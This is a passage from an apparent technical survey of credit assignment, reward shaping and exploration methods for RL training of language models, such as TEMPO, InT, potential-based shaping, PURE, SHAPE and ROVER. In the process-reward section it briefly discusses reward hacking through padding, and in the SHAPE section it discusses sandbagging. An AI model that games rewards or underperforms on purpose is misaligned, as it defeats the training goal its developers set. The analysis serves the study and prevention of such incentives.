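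TEMPO, from Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, avoids extra sampling altogether. Responses to the same prompt often begin with the same tokens, so an ordinary group already forms a tree. TEMPO estimates a prefix's value as the average score of the responses that share it, and adds the change in value to GRPO's advantage:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R) + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

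The change is zero except where responses part, which can happen at no more than five prefixes in a group of six.

However, these averages add less information than they seem to. Suppose the six responses in the two-token example are AA, AA, AB, BA, BA and BB. The average score is 1/2 overall and 2/3 after a first A. Before the division, GRPO gives the three first A tokens weights of +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, a total of +0.5. TEMPO's correction gives each of them +1/6, which is the same total. All three tokens have the same prefix and therefore the same gradient, so only their total weight affects the update, and adding the correction doubles it. At later branches, the correction also uses a more local baseline, the average score of responses that share the prefix. Leaving clipping aside, TEMPO is in effect GRPO with about twice the weight on the tokens where responses diverge.

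That may still be worth doing, since those tokens tend to be real decisions. Tran and colleagues report these accuracies on the datasets used for training:

| Model and test | GRPO | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 82.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 87.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medical questions | 56.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, medical questions | 76.1% | 79.2% |

On the larger model, TEMPO reached GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times faster in mathematics and 1.6 times faster in medicine. But the size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate test of the smaller model on MATH, with group sizes from three to nine, TEMPO led by only 0.5 to 2 points. It also helped least on prompts whose responses diverged almost immediately, and such early divergence is likely to be common in long reasoning.

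### How many continuations one token needs

Suppose a prefix has a value near 0.5 and the next token changes it by 0.05. With $n$ continuations on each side of the token, the estimated change has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}.$$

For a change of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, $n$ has to be 800 continuations per prefix, or about 720,000 for a 900-token response. Even then, when the true change is 0.05, the estimated change would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Fewer continuations are needed when the outcome is nearly certain, about 150 per prefix for values around 0.95. Replay noise from re-feeding the prefix can add to the error.

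Actual experiments use far fewer continuations. With VinePPO's nine, the standard error of a change in value can be as large as 0.24. *ExTra* (2026), which tested whether a model's uncertainty predicts the value of a prefix, sampled 16 continuations from each of 600 prefixes, or 9,600 in total. The standard error of each value could still be as large as 0.125.

Training can tolerate this noise because each update averages over thousands of steps, and unbiased errors largely cancel. The noise is a much bigger problem when interpreting the credit of a single step. In one example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, the model writes $\frac{4+3c}{7} + 2$ as a single fraction. Rewriting 2 as $\frac{14}{7}$ has an estimated advantage of −0.3, and combining the two fractions has +0.4. Both steps are correct and routine. They say that the steps affect the chance of success without being wrong or insightful,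 but a single value estimate that was too low for the prefix ending after the first step would produce the same pattern.

### Using a reference solution

Two methods from 2026 use a known solution to the problem to reduce the number of samples needed to measure values. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) show the model one of its own failed responses next to a reference solution. The model checks its steps in order, finds the first mistake and writes a replacement for that step, called an intervention. Interventions are usually shorter than 200 tokens, while full responses average almost 7,000. The method drops any intervention that reveals the final answer.

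Yang and colleagues tried this on 334 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They then had the model continue from different points without showing it the reference solution.

| Starting point | Correct continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| Correct steps before the mistake | 0.073% | 31 |
| The same steps plus the mistake | 0.071% | 29 |
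| The same steps plus an intervention | 1.56% | 80 |
| The same, but with an intervention written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |

The low percentages don't fit the stated 32 continuations per problem. At 0.071%, 32 per problem would give about eight correct continuations, too few to cover 29 problems, so either there were more continuations or one of the figures is wrong. The improvement from interventions is large on both measures, but most of it depends on the reference solution.

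To train on the interventions, Yang and colleagues fine-tune the model to imitate the correct steps plus the replacement, leaving out the rest of the solution. In a test on 235 problems, the model trained this way solved 202 at least once, compared with 111 when the training text included the rest. They suggest that copying complete solutions discourages the model from exploring alternatives. They still use sampling to filter interventions, keeping each one only if at least one of 32 continuations succeeds, but they do this once before reinforcement learning rather than at every update.

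After 400 updates with GRPO, the model trained with InT scored 25.6% on problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a benchmark at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, up from 11.7%. GRPO without interventions reached 23.5%, so InT contributed about two of the 14 points. Yang and colleagues report a larger average lead over plain GRPO, 33.7 to 28.3, but that average includes the training problems. On the four test benchmarks alone, the averages are 34.9 and 32.0.

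Progressive point matching rewards partial progress during reinforcement learning itself. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) turns a reference solution into a list of intermediate results and divides each response into segments. A judge model counts how many of those results the response has reached by the end of each segment, and the segment's reward is the increase in that count. The rewards add up to the final count, just as advantages add up to the score minus the starting value, but this method uses a judge to read the text, so it doesn't need to sample continuations.

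To avoid penalising correct solutions that take a different route from the reference, the method counts every intermediate result as reached once the response reaches the final answer. Fu and colleagues prove that if some policy can solve the problem every time, the best policies are the same as with the final score alone. Otherwise, maximising points can conflict with maximising the final score. For example, a policy that always collects 80% of the points but never reaches the final answer would earn more points on average than one that solves the problem half the time and otherwise collects nothing.

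The benefit should grow with the number of necessary results. If a response needs $n$ of them and reaches each with probability $p$ once it has the earlier ones, the useful signal in the gradient, relative to its noise, shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$ when only the final answer earns a reward. At $p = 0.8$, going from 8 results to 24 makes it about six times weaker. With a reward for each segment, the ratio falls no faster than $1/\log n$ under the paper's assumptions. Fu and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on synthetic word problems of increasing length, training each method on 400 million tokens:

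| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only, GRPO | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Points reached, one reward per response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, one reward per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, rewarding segments was slightly worse than GRPO. At 24 steps it was the only version that clearly helped, and comparing the last two rows shows that the gain there came from assigning credit locally. On ordinary competition problems, rewarding segments had lower first-attempt accuracy than GRPO on AIME 2025 (53.5% against 56.0%) but higher on HMMT 2025 (37.9% against 35.4%).

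The method depends on an accurate judge. Fu and colleagues calibrate the judge by giving the policy increasingly long parts of the reference solution and checking whether the judge's count rises with the policy's measured success rate. Their best prompt gave a rank correlation of 0.86, versus 0.77 for a standard grading prompt. This is a good use of branching, because a limited set of continuations can validate a judge that then scores the whole training run.

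### What an advantage does not tell

In the table of interventions, writing a series of correct steps left the chance of success no higher than starting from scratch, and the mistake that followed lowered it by only about 0.001 percentage points. Exact advantages would therefore give the correct steps almost no credit and the mistake almost no blame. These advantages would be accurate, because an advantage measures only how a choice changes the current model's chance of success, and the model was going to fail anyway.

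A sound step receives little or no credit if the model usually fails to follow it up, as with the first B of BB. A necessary step also receives no credit if the model always takes it, because there is no alternative to compare it with. If the score depends only on the final answer, faulty reasoning that makes the right answer more likely has a positive advantage.

In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, Zhang (2026) argues that credit is undefined until one specifies the alternative action and the policy that continues afterwards. Changing either can change the credit. Advantages compare a token with the current policy's average choice and assume that the same policy writes the rest. This is the right comparison for a small policy update, but not for judging whether a step is logically correct or would be useful to a better model.

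For deterministic environments, Lu and colleagues change the second part of the comparison to use the best continuation found so far instead of the average. Once a search has found both AA and BB, either first token gets a credit of +0.62 if later gains count in full, since both can lead to a perfect score. This makes sense for text because the same tokens always recreate the same response. In random environments, they keep the average because a good outcome may have been luck.

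The best continuation may also be one that the policy will rarely produce, and using it means the update no longer follows the gradient of the average score. On five simulated robot tasks with deterministic transitions, using the best continuation instead of the average raised the mean improvement over PPO from 8.0% to 18.7%. On mathematics, the full method beat PPO by 0.7 to 2.3 points across four Qwen3 models with the same number of rollouts. That gain also reflects how the method chooses where to branch.

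## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

Measuring each token's effect takes many samples, so developers often reward progress directly, for example with a small bonus for every step that looks sound. The model may then learn to collect bonuses instead of solving problems. A theorem from 1999 describes which bonuses leave the goal unchanged in any Markov decision process. For text generation, bonuses meet this condition if they add up to the same total for every response to a given prompt.

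### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a developer can safely add any reward that is a difference in potential. A potential $\Phi(s)$ is a number attached to each state, usually a guess at how promising the state is. The added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the discounted sum telescopes:

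$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the prompt, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and the same policies remain optimal.

In the two-token example, suppose the potentials are the exact values, 0.38 at the start and 0.2 after a first B. The rewards for the two tokens of BB are then their advantages, −0.18 and 0.8, which add up to 0.62. If the potential after the first B is instead 5, which is far too high, the rewards are 4.62 and −4, which still add up to 0.62.

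The theorem requires the discount $\gamma$ in the added reward to match the discount in the return, or the terms do not cancel. It also requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. If the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the totals without discounting are 1,000 and 110, and the agent learns to prefer the worthless goal. Without discounting, the final potential can be any constant, as long as it is the same for every ending. For text, the endings include responses cut off by the length limit.

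The last condition, that the potential stays fixed, is stricter than necessary. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training. The sum still telescopes if each state has the same potential when the episode enters it as when it leaves. A developer can ensure this by updating the potential only after scoring a full batch of responses.

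### Adding up the bonuses

Suppose the soda-can robot earns a bonus of 0.1 for each search. It can search until its battery is low, recharge and start again. Without discounting, potential differences add up to zero around that loop but the bonuses do not, so the robot may search just to collect them. According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, adding potential differences and rescaling the whole reward are the only changes that never alter which policies are optimal, unless one assumes more about the decision process.

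In text generation, one can assume more. A prefix contains its whole history, so the sum of the bonuses so far is a function of the prefix and can itself serve as the potential. For a token bonus $g$ and $\gamma = 1$,

$$\Phi(s_t) = \sum_{k<t} g(s_k,a_k), \qquad g(s_t,a_t) = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Any bonus that depends only on the text up to and including the current token therefore has the required form. Only the condition at the end of the response, where this potential equals the total bonus, keeps the goal unchanged. The condition holds if the total is the same for every response to a prompt. Otherwise, training maximizes the score plus the total, which may no longer favor correct answers.

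Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each plausible step earns 0.1. A wrong answer with 20 plausible steps then beats a correct one with five:

| Reward | Wrong answer, 20 steps | Correct answer, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0 | 1 |
| Plus 0.1 for each plausible step | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| The same, with the potential set to zero at the end | 0 | 1 |
| Final answer plus the lowest step reward | 0.1 | 1.1 |

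The model can't return to an earlier state to collect a bonus again, but it can collect extra bonuses just as effectively by writing more steps. Setting the final potential to zero subtracts the accumulated bonus at the last token, so the wrong answer's last token earns −2.0. The per-token penalty for departing from the reference policy also fails the check for leaving the goal unchanged, but it is meant to change what training maximises.

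None of this requires determinism. Even if a tool or user replies at random, the transcript still contains every earlier bonus, as long as the software keeps the full history. Yi and Song (2026) prove the shaping theorem in *HARNESSMDP* for a controller that decides when a tool-using agent should retrieve information, check its work or submit an answer. They also show that a direct bonus for an action such as checking can change the best policy, because it may make unnecessary checks worthwhile. Their controller learns only from the quality of the finished task.

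Trimming the context can break the argument, because the total so far may no longer be a function of the state.

### What safe shaping can still do

A bonus that passes the check might still speed up learning, but many language-model algorithms leave it little room to do so. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the update weights each token by the actual rewards from that point on, known as the Monte Carlo return. With shaping, that return is

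$$R(x,y) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The potential at $s_t$ does not depend on the token chosen there, so shaping only adds a baseline. If the potential is close to the value of the prefix, the gradient becomes less noisy. If the potentials are off by 10 in random directions, the gradient is still correct on average, but the noise makes the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1 hard to detect.

An accurate critic cancels even this effect. When trained on the shaped rewards, it predicts $V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)$, and subtracting that prediction from the shaped return leaves $R - V(s_t)$, the same as without shaping. Shaping therefore helps only while the critic is inaccurate. It is like starting the critic's predictions at $\Phi$ instead of zero, so the benefit depends mostly on how closely $\Phi$ approximates $V$.

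In GRPO and RLOO, shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from the total score of every response in a group. The group baseline cancels this shift, so the advantages don't change. If adding a bonus to each response's score in a GRPO run does change the advantages, the bonus is not potential-based shaping with zero potential at the end of the response.

Shaping with Monte Carlo returns also cannot improve a policy that always fails. Each token's weight is then $-\Phi(s_t)$ regardless of which token the policy chose, so the average gradient is zero. These results follow from the telescoping sum alone, so they also hold in random environments.

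### Why the total is enough on average

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, start from the opposite problem. Suppose every token has a true reward $r_k$, but the trainer sees only the total for the whole response. Their Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem says that the trainer can still estimate the correct gradient without bias. At any position $t$, the total splits into two parts:

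$$R(x,y) = \underbrace{\sum_{k<t} r_k}_{\text{fixed by the prefix}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k\ge t} r_k}_{\text{needed for token } t}.$$

A trainer who knew the token rewards would update each token using only the rewards from that token onward. The total score also includes the earlier rewards, but the prefix has already determined them, so they act as a baseline and don't change the expected gradient. This holds for any token rewards that add up to the score.

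He et al. conclude that methods such as RLOO and GRPO can do "token-level modeling". By their definition, this means only that the gradient estimate is unbiased, but it can still be imprecise. If a response earns independent rewards of equal variance at 100 steps, the total has 100 times the variance of the last step's reward, so using the total to update the last step adds the noise from the 99 earlier rewards. They recognise this problem, and their algorithm, TRePO, estimates values by sampling continuations at selected prefixes, much as VinePPO does. Their theorem also fits RLOO better than GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the objective.

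The title overstates the result in another way. A reward based only on checking the final answer omits the harm done by a dangerous instruction halfway through a response, and no theorem can recover what the total reward omits. The theorem also does not rule out the efficiency gains that Zhong and colleagues proved for more informative token rewards.

### Spreading the score with hindsight

Attention-based credit lets later tokens change earlier rewards, which the split above assumes cannot happen. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a preference model to score the finished response, then divides the score $R$ among the tokens using the model's attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each token. Token $i$ earns $\alpha_i R$, where $\alpha_i$ is its weight and the weights add up to 1. This takes almost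 no extra compute because the preference model has already calculated the weights.

Chan and colleagues add these rewards to the original score or mix the two. They describe the result as potential-based shaping, with the potential

$$\Phi(s_t) = R\sum_{i<t}\alpha_i.$$

But the score and the attention weights depend on text that the model has not yet written at $s_t$, so this is not a function of the prefix. It also ends at $R$ instead of zero. The goal still doesn't change, because the total is $2R$ if the rewards are added and $R$ if they are mixed, and the same policy has the highest average total in both cases.

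The update can still favor a worse response. Suppose AA scores 1 and AB scores 0.5, and the preference model puts 80% of its attention on the first token in AA but only 20% in AB. The second token then gets a reward of 0.2 in AA and 0.4 in AB. An algorithm that credits each token with the rewards from that point on, as PPO does at $\lambda = 1$, will favor AB because it leaves out the second token's effect on the first token's reward. Crediting every token with the full total would fix this but undo the redistribution.

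A safe bonus must therefore depend only on the text up to its own token and have the same total for every response. The attention rewards don't meet the first requirement, yet Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training with them on three tasks. A likely reason is that, at PPO's usual $\lambda$, almost none of a final score reaches the early tokens directly. Spreading the score moves some of it closer to those tokens, which can help when the critic is poor.

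### Scoring each reasoning step

A process reward model is a network trained to score each step of a solution. Its scores usually depend only on the text so far, but their sum depends on how many steps the language model writes, as in the 20-step example. This makes the sum easy to exploit, and exploiting it is a form of reward hacking.

*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes a method called PURE, which scores a response by its worst step:

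$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)\big].$$

Adding another step can never raise the minimum, so padding no longer helps. In the last row of the table above, this puts the correct answer first again. It also matches how developers use process reward models at test time to select among finished responses.

PURE still changes the goal. The minimum score so far is a function of the prefix, so its step-to-step changes are differences in potential, but the final minimum varies between responses. A short series of obvious statements can have a high minimum without solving the problem. PURE removes the incentive to pad, but it still depends on a scorer that can detect incomplete answers.

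### A potential based on length

Three papers from 2026 offer guarantees for more elaborate rewards. LenVM, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, predicts how much text remains. It assigns each token a reward of $-(1-\gamma)$, so if a response will have $L$ tokens, the return after $t$ of them is

$$G_t = -(1-\gamma^{L-t}).$$

This is close to −1 when much text remains and rises to 0 at the end of the response. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and 1,000 tokens left, it is −0.63. The training targets come from finished responses, so no human labeling is needed.

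Zhang and colleagues suggest using a frozen copy of this predictor as a potential, with zero at the end-of-sequence token and the same discount as the task reward. This satisfies all the conditions. But developers usually set the task discount to 1, and keeping 0.999 in the shaping reward would then leave the following sum in addition to $-\Phi(s_0)$:

$$-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{L-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

Because the potential is negative, this adds reward for every extra token, even though the potential is meant to mark progress towards the end of the response. If the predictions are accurate, a 1,000-token response gains about 0.37 and a 5,000-token response gains about 4.0, which is more than the reward for a correct answer.

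Even with the right discount, the shaping would have no effect in GRPO. With Monte Carlo returns, it would act only as a baseline, and would reduce noise only if the remaining length helped to predict the score. Zhang and colleagues did not use it in reinforcement learning, so any gain in training speed is a conjecture. Correct shaping gives no overall preference for shorter answers, so a developer who wants them needs a different method. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the length reward to the objective, and acknowledge that this changes the goal.

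### A discount that depends on length

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, deliberately change the discount to discourage wordy reasoning. They divide a response into segments at places where the model was uncertain. At each boundary, they make the model answer immediately, allowing about 16 tokens, and repeat this several times. The share of correct answers is the potential. Segment $k$ receives

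$$A_k = R + \alpha\big(\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big),$$

where $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. Long segments therefore pay a tax, which is largest when the model could already answer correctly. Its maximum is $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$ per segment, or 0.24 over the eight segments used for the smaller models.

The tax varies between responses, so the shaping theorem does not apply, as Ai and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that when $\alpha$ is below 0.5, every correct response has a higher total than every wrong one. This result rules out the 20-step problem, but it compares individual responses, not policies, so a model that cannot always be right might still lose some accuracy in exchange for shorter answers.

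The update also departs from the theorem by crediting each segment with only one change in potential, and it would do so even with a constant discount of 1. In a full return, the later changes would cancel $\Phi(s_{k+1})$. Here that term remains and pushes each segment towards text from which the model can answer at once. This would be harmless if $\Phi$ were the true value, but the chance of answering immediately can be low halfway through a good solution.

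The results are still good. The table shows average accuracy and response length on five mathematics benchmarks. MRT, an earlier method, uses $R + \alpha(R - \Phi(s_k))$ as the weight.

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
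| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

MRT's formula doesn't support Ai and colleagues' claim that MRT encourages sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gets into a bad position to earn a larger bonus for recovering. $\Phi(s_k)$ is already fixed when segment $k$ begins, and MRT does not pass the bonus back to earlier segments. On average, the extra term is another copy of the ordinary policy gradient with a baseline. This doesn't explain why MRT produces shorter answers, but clipping or less noisy updates might.

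Their explanation for a failed run is also too strong. Training collapsed when they lowered the minimum discount to 0.7. They call this "mathematically inevitable" because a step that raises the potential from 7/8 to 1 then gets a negative shaping reward. But that reward is only $0.3 \times (0.7 - 0.875) \approx -0.05$, while the outcome reward is 1. The collapse is a good reason to keep the tax small, but such a small negative reward does not explain it.

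### A bonus for good reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, make a stronger claim. They train a thinking reward model to compare correct solutions by how well organised, efficient and sound the reasoning is. Its score $q$, converted to a number between 0 and 1, adjusts the reward for a correct answer:

$$r = R\,(1-\alpha+\alpha q), \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

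Wrong answers get a reward of 0, and correct ones get between 0.8 and 1. Zhang and colleagues say this reward preserves the set of optimal policies. Their proof uses a potential that is zero if the final answer is wrong and otherwise equals the thinking score so far. This potential depends on an answer the model has not yet written, and when the answer is correct, the potential at the end equals the thinking score instead of zero.

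Two correct responses with thinking scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a counterexample. The original reward is 1 for both, so a policy that writes either one is optimal. The new rewards are 0.98 and 0.82, so only the first response remains optimal. The method is designed to prefer correct responses with higher thinking scores, so it cannot leave the set of optimal policies unchanged.

If some policy can always be correct, every policy that maximizes the new reward is always correct too. Otherwise, the new reward can favor a less accurate policy. For example, a policy that is right 85% of the time and earns 0.82 per correct answer averages 0.70, while one that is right 75% of the time and earns 0.98 per correct answer averages 0.74. Even so, a policy that maximizes the new reward must have at least 80% of the best achievable accuracy.

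GRPO can give the bonus far more influence than you would expect from $\alpha = 0.2$. Suppose all the responses in a group are correct, but half get a reward of 0.98 and half get 0.82. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as in a group where half the answers are wrong. With the original reward, the all-correct group would have had no effect.

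This influence seems to have helped in the experiments. The comparison includes ReasonFlux, an existing process reward model, used in the same formula. The figures are average accuracies on five science and general reasoning benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and subject | Answer only | With ReasonFlux | With the thinking reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, science and reasoning | 17.3% | 17.5% | 19.4% |
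| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 32.5% | 33.3% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science and reasoning | 27.9% | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 44.0% | 44.5% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science and reasoning | 27.9% | 29.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 20.4% | 23.2% | 24.2% |

On Llama, ReasonFlux provided about half the gain in science and reasoning and nearly three quarters of the gain in mathematics, so much of the improvement did not depend on the new reward model. Accuracy rose in every row even though the guarantee does not hold. Changing the goal can be worthwhile, but only measuring accuracy can show whether it is, and a developer who relied on the proof might not think to check for a drop.

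## Finding correct answers the model rarely produces

If a model never samples a correct answer to a problem, every response scores zero, and neither a better baseline nor a safe bonus gives the update a direction. Exploration is the search for that first correct answer. In most of reinforcement learning, exploration must also discover how the environment behaves. For example, *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) studies games where the learner knows the rewards but not how its opponent will move. In plain text generation, the trainer can write any prefix directly, and only the scores of finished responses are unknown, but exploration is still difficult because there are so many possible responses.

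Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 0.001. The chance that a group of 16 responses contains a success is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{16}\approx 0.016.$$

In the other 98.4% of groups, all scores are equal, so GRPO and RLOO learn nothing from the problem. One success takes about 1,000 responses on average, however the trainer groups them. Such problems are common. In *POPE* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct found a correct answer to fewer than half the problems in a standard mathematics training set, even with 32 attempts at each. A model may still be able to solve a problem it has failed 32 times, since a model with a 9% success rate would fail all 32 attempts about one time in 20.

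### What a random policy's values reveal

In principle, the known tree makes the search simple. As described earlier, He and colleagues proved that the values of a uniformly random policy are enough to choose tokens optimally, because a token's value is zero only if no correct answer can be reached from it. If a correct answer exists within the length limit, always choosing the token with the highest value will reach one.

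In the two-token example, the random policy gives both first tokens a value of 0.5, and either one can lead to a perfect response. The trained policy's values, 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, favor A only because that policy continues poorly after B.

A random-policy value measures how common correct continuations are, not how good the best one is. The rule can fail when transitions are random, as shown earlier, or when scores have more than two levels. Suppose token $a$ leads to four equally likely continuations, one scoring 1 and three scoring 0, so its random-policy value is 0.25 and its best value is 1. If every response that starts with token $b$ scores 0.5, the rule leads to choosing $b$, even though $a$ can reach 1. The same error occurs if the environment flips a coin after $b$ to assign a score of 1 or 0, whatever the model writes.

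With deterministic transitions and scores of 0 or 1, a value of 0.5 would mean that half of the random continuations after $b$ were correct, so choosing $b$ would be safe.

The theorem does not help to find the values. If a correct answer requires 20 particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, random typing produces it with probability $10^{-94}$. The practical algorithm, ROVER, therefore departs from the theorem in almost every respect. It samples from the current model and represents action values as

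$$Q(s,a)=\rho\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\big),$$

with the temperature $\rho$ set to 1. Because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ changes with every batch, these values restart at zero each time and never settle on those of one fixed policy. ROVER also subtracts the group's average from each score and gives the result, $\tilde r$, to every token. Dead ends then no longer have a value of zero, which the proof relies on. The training target for a token is

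$$\tilde r+\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{a'\in\mathcal V}Q(s_{t+1},a'),$$

where $\mathcal V$ is the vocabulary. The random policy survives only in this unweighted average.

He and colleagues show that for small updates the gradient is close to that of GRPO without the standard deviation, plus the effect of the average. On the first mini-batch of each round, the old and new policies are identical and the average is zero, so the update follows the ordinary policy gradient. The average matters later in the round, and removing it made responses shorter and much less varied. A likely reason is that the average falls at prefixes where the last few updates made most tokens less likely, so the target discourages text that leads to them and the policy narrows more slowly. This explanation has little to do with random policies.

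The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO | ROVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.3% | 32.9% | 35.3% | 34.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 28.8% | 38.2% | 39.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |

On the larger model, ROVER also beat the best alternative on three hard competitions by 16.8 points in pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. These are strong results for the algorithm, but they don't test the theorem.

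A toy experiment in the same paper comes closer to a test, but its results don't match the theorem. To keep answers varied, He and colleagues sample tokens in proportion to $e^{Q/\rho}$ instead of always taking the highest-valued one. The task uses three-letter strings from a four-letter alphabet, and four of the strings are correct. With exact random-policy values and $\rho=1$, this rule would produce a correct string about 14% of the time. They report 100%, so the learned values must have differed from the theorem's. The rule would do far worse with a real vocabulary, because the best token would get at most 2.7 times the weight of each of thousands of useless ones.

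### Coverage by the starting model

Searching from a pretrained model is feasible because it already puts far more probability on sensible text than random typing does. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under a penalty for departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then

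$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If $\pi^*$ always writes one answer that the starting model writes once in 1,000 attempts, $C$ is 1,000. A smaller $C$ means better coverage.

As Foster and colleagues point out, known deterministic transitions reduce the statistical problem to a contextual bandit, with only the rewards left to learn. They then separate the cost of scoring responses from the cost of generating them. The number of responses to score need not grow with $C$, because a learner can fit a model of the reward and score only informative responses. The number to generate does grow. In the worst case, any algorithm that can reach the model only by sampling needs about

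$$\min\big(C,\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big)$$

samples, unless it scores a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Their proof hides a single good response that the model almost never writes.

The distinction is useful when scoring requires a human expert or a slow experiment. For mathematics with an automatic checker, most of the compute goes to generating answers, so choosing carefully which ones to score saves little.

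### Restarting from partial solutions

A model can have good coverage of each step but poor coverage of whole responses. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it writes the full solution about once in a million attempts, yet the coverage coefficient for a single step is only 2. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that restarts from saved prefixes, learns the last step first and works backwards. Its computation grows with the single-step coefficient rather than the whole-response coefficient. It also needs the optimal policy to have a simple mathematical form at every token, because a final score does not identify which step was right. The reduction in computation depends on being able to restart freely from earlier states, so the algorithm also works in non-deterministic environments that allow this.

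When reference solutions are available, a simpler method is to give the model the start of a correct solution and let it write the rest. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), the success rate rose almost steadily with the length of the supplied prefix. The method adjusts that length to keep the success rate near an intermediate target, because earlier work found that the learning signal is strongest at around 50%. The model also generates less text per attempt. With the same compute, the method completed about 2.1 passes over the training problems, compared with one for GRPO, and the model kept improving after GRPO had levelled off.

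Practice from the middle of a solution can help a model that must later start from the beginning. Suppose the model finds the right approach to a problem 5% of the time, and from there finishes correctly 2% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.1%. If practice from the right approach raises the 2% to 50%, the overall rate rises to 2.5%, even if the model finds the approach no more often. A group of 16 full attempts then has a 33% chance of containing at least one success, which is often enough for ordinary training to work.

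In *POPE*, giving the model a short prefix from a reference solution restored the training signal on hard problems, even though complete reference solutions can be poor material to imitate. Mixing in easy problems sped up progress on the easy ones but often stalled or reversed it on the hard ones. *ExpRL* (2026) uses reference solutions to reward partial progress in a preliminary stage, then rewards only the final answer. Both methods need a reference solution, so neither can be used on a problem that nobody has solved.

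### Counting answers instead of prefixes

Without a reference solution, the trainer can reward novelty. The classic rule for problems with a single repeated choice is the upper confidence bound (UCB). As *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) sets out, at time $t$ it chooses the action with the highest

$$\hat R(a)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n(a)}},$$

where $\hat R(a)$ is the average reward so far and $n(a)$ the number of times the learner has tried that action. Later methods applied the idea to Markov decision processes by counting each pair of state and action.

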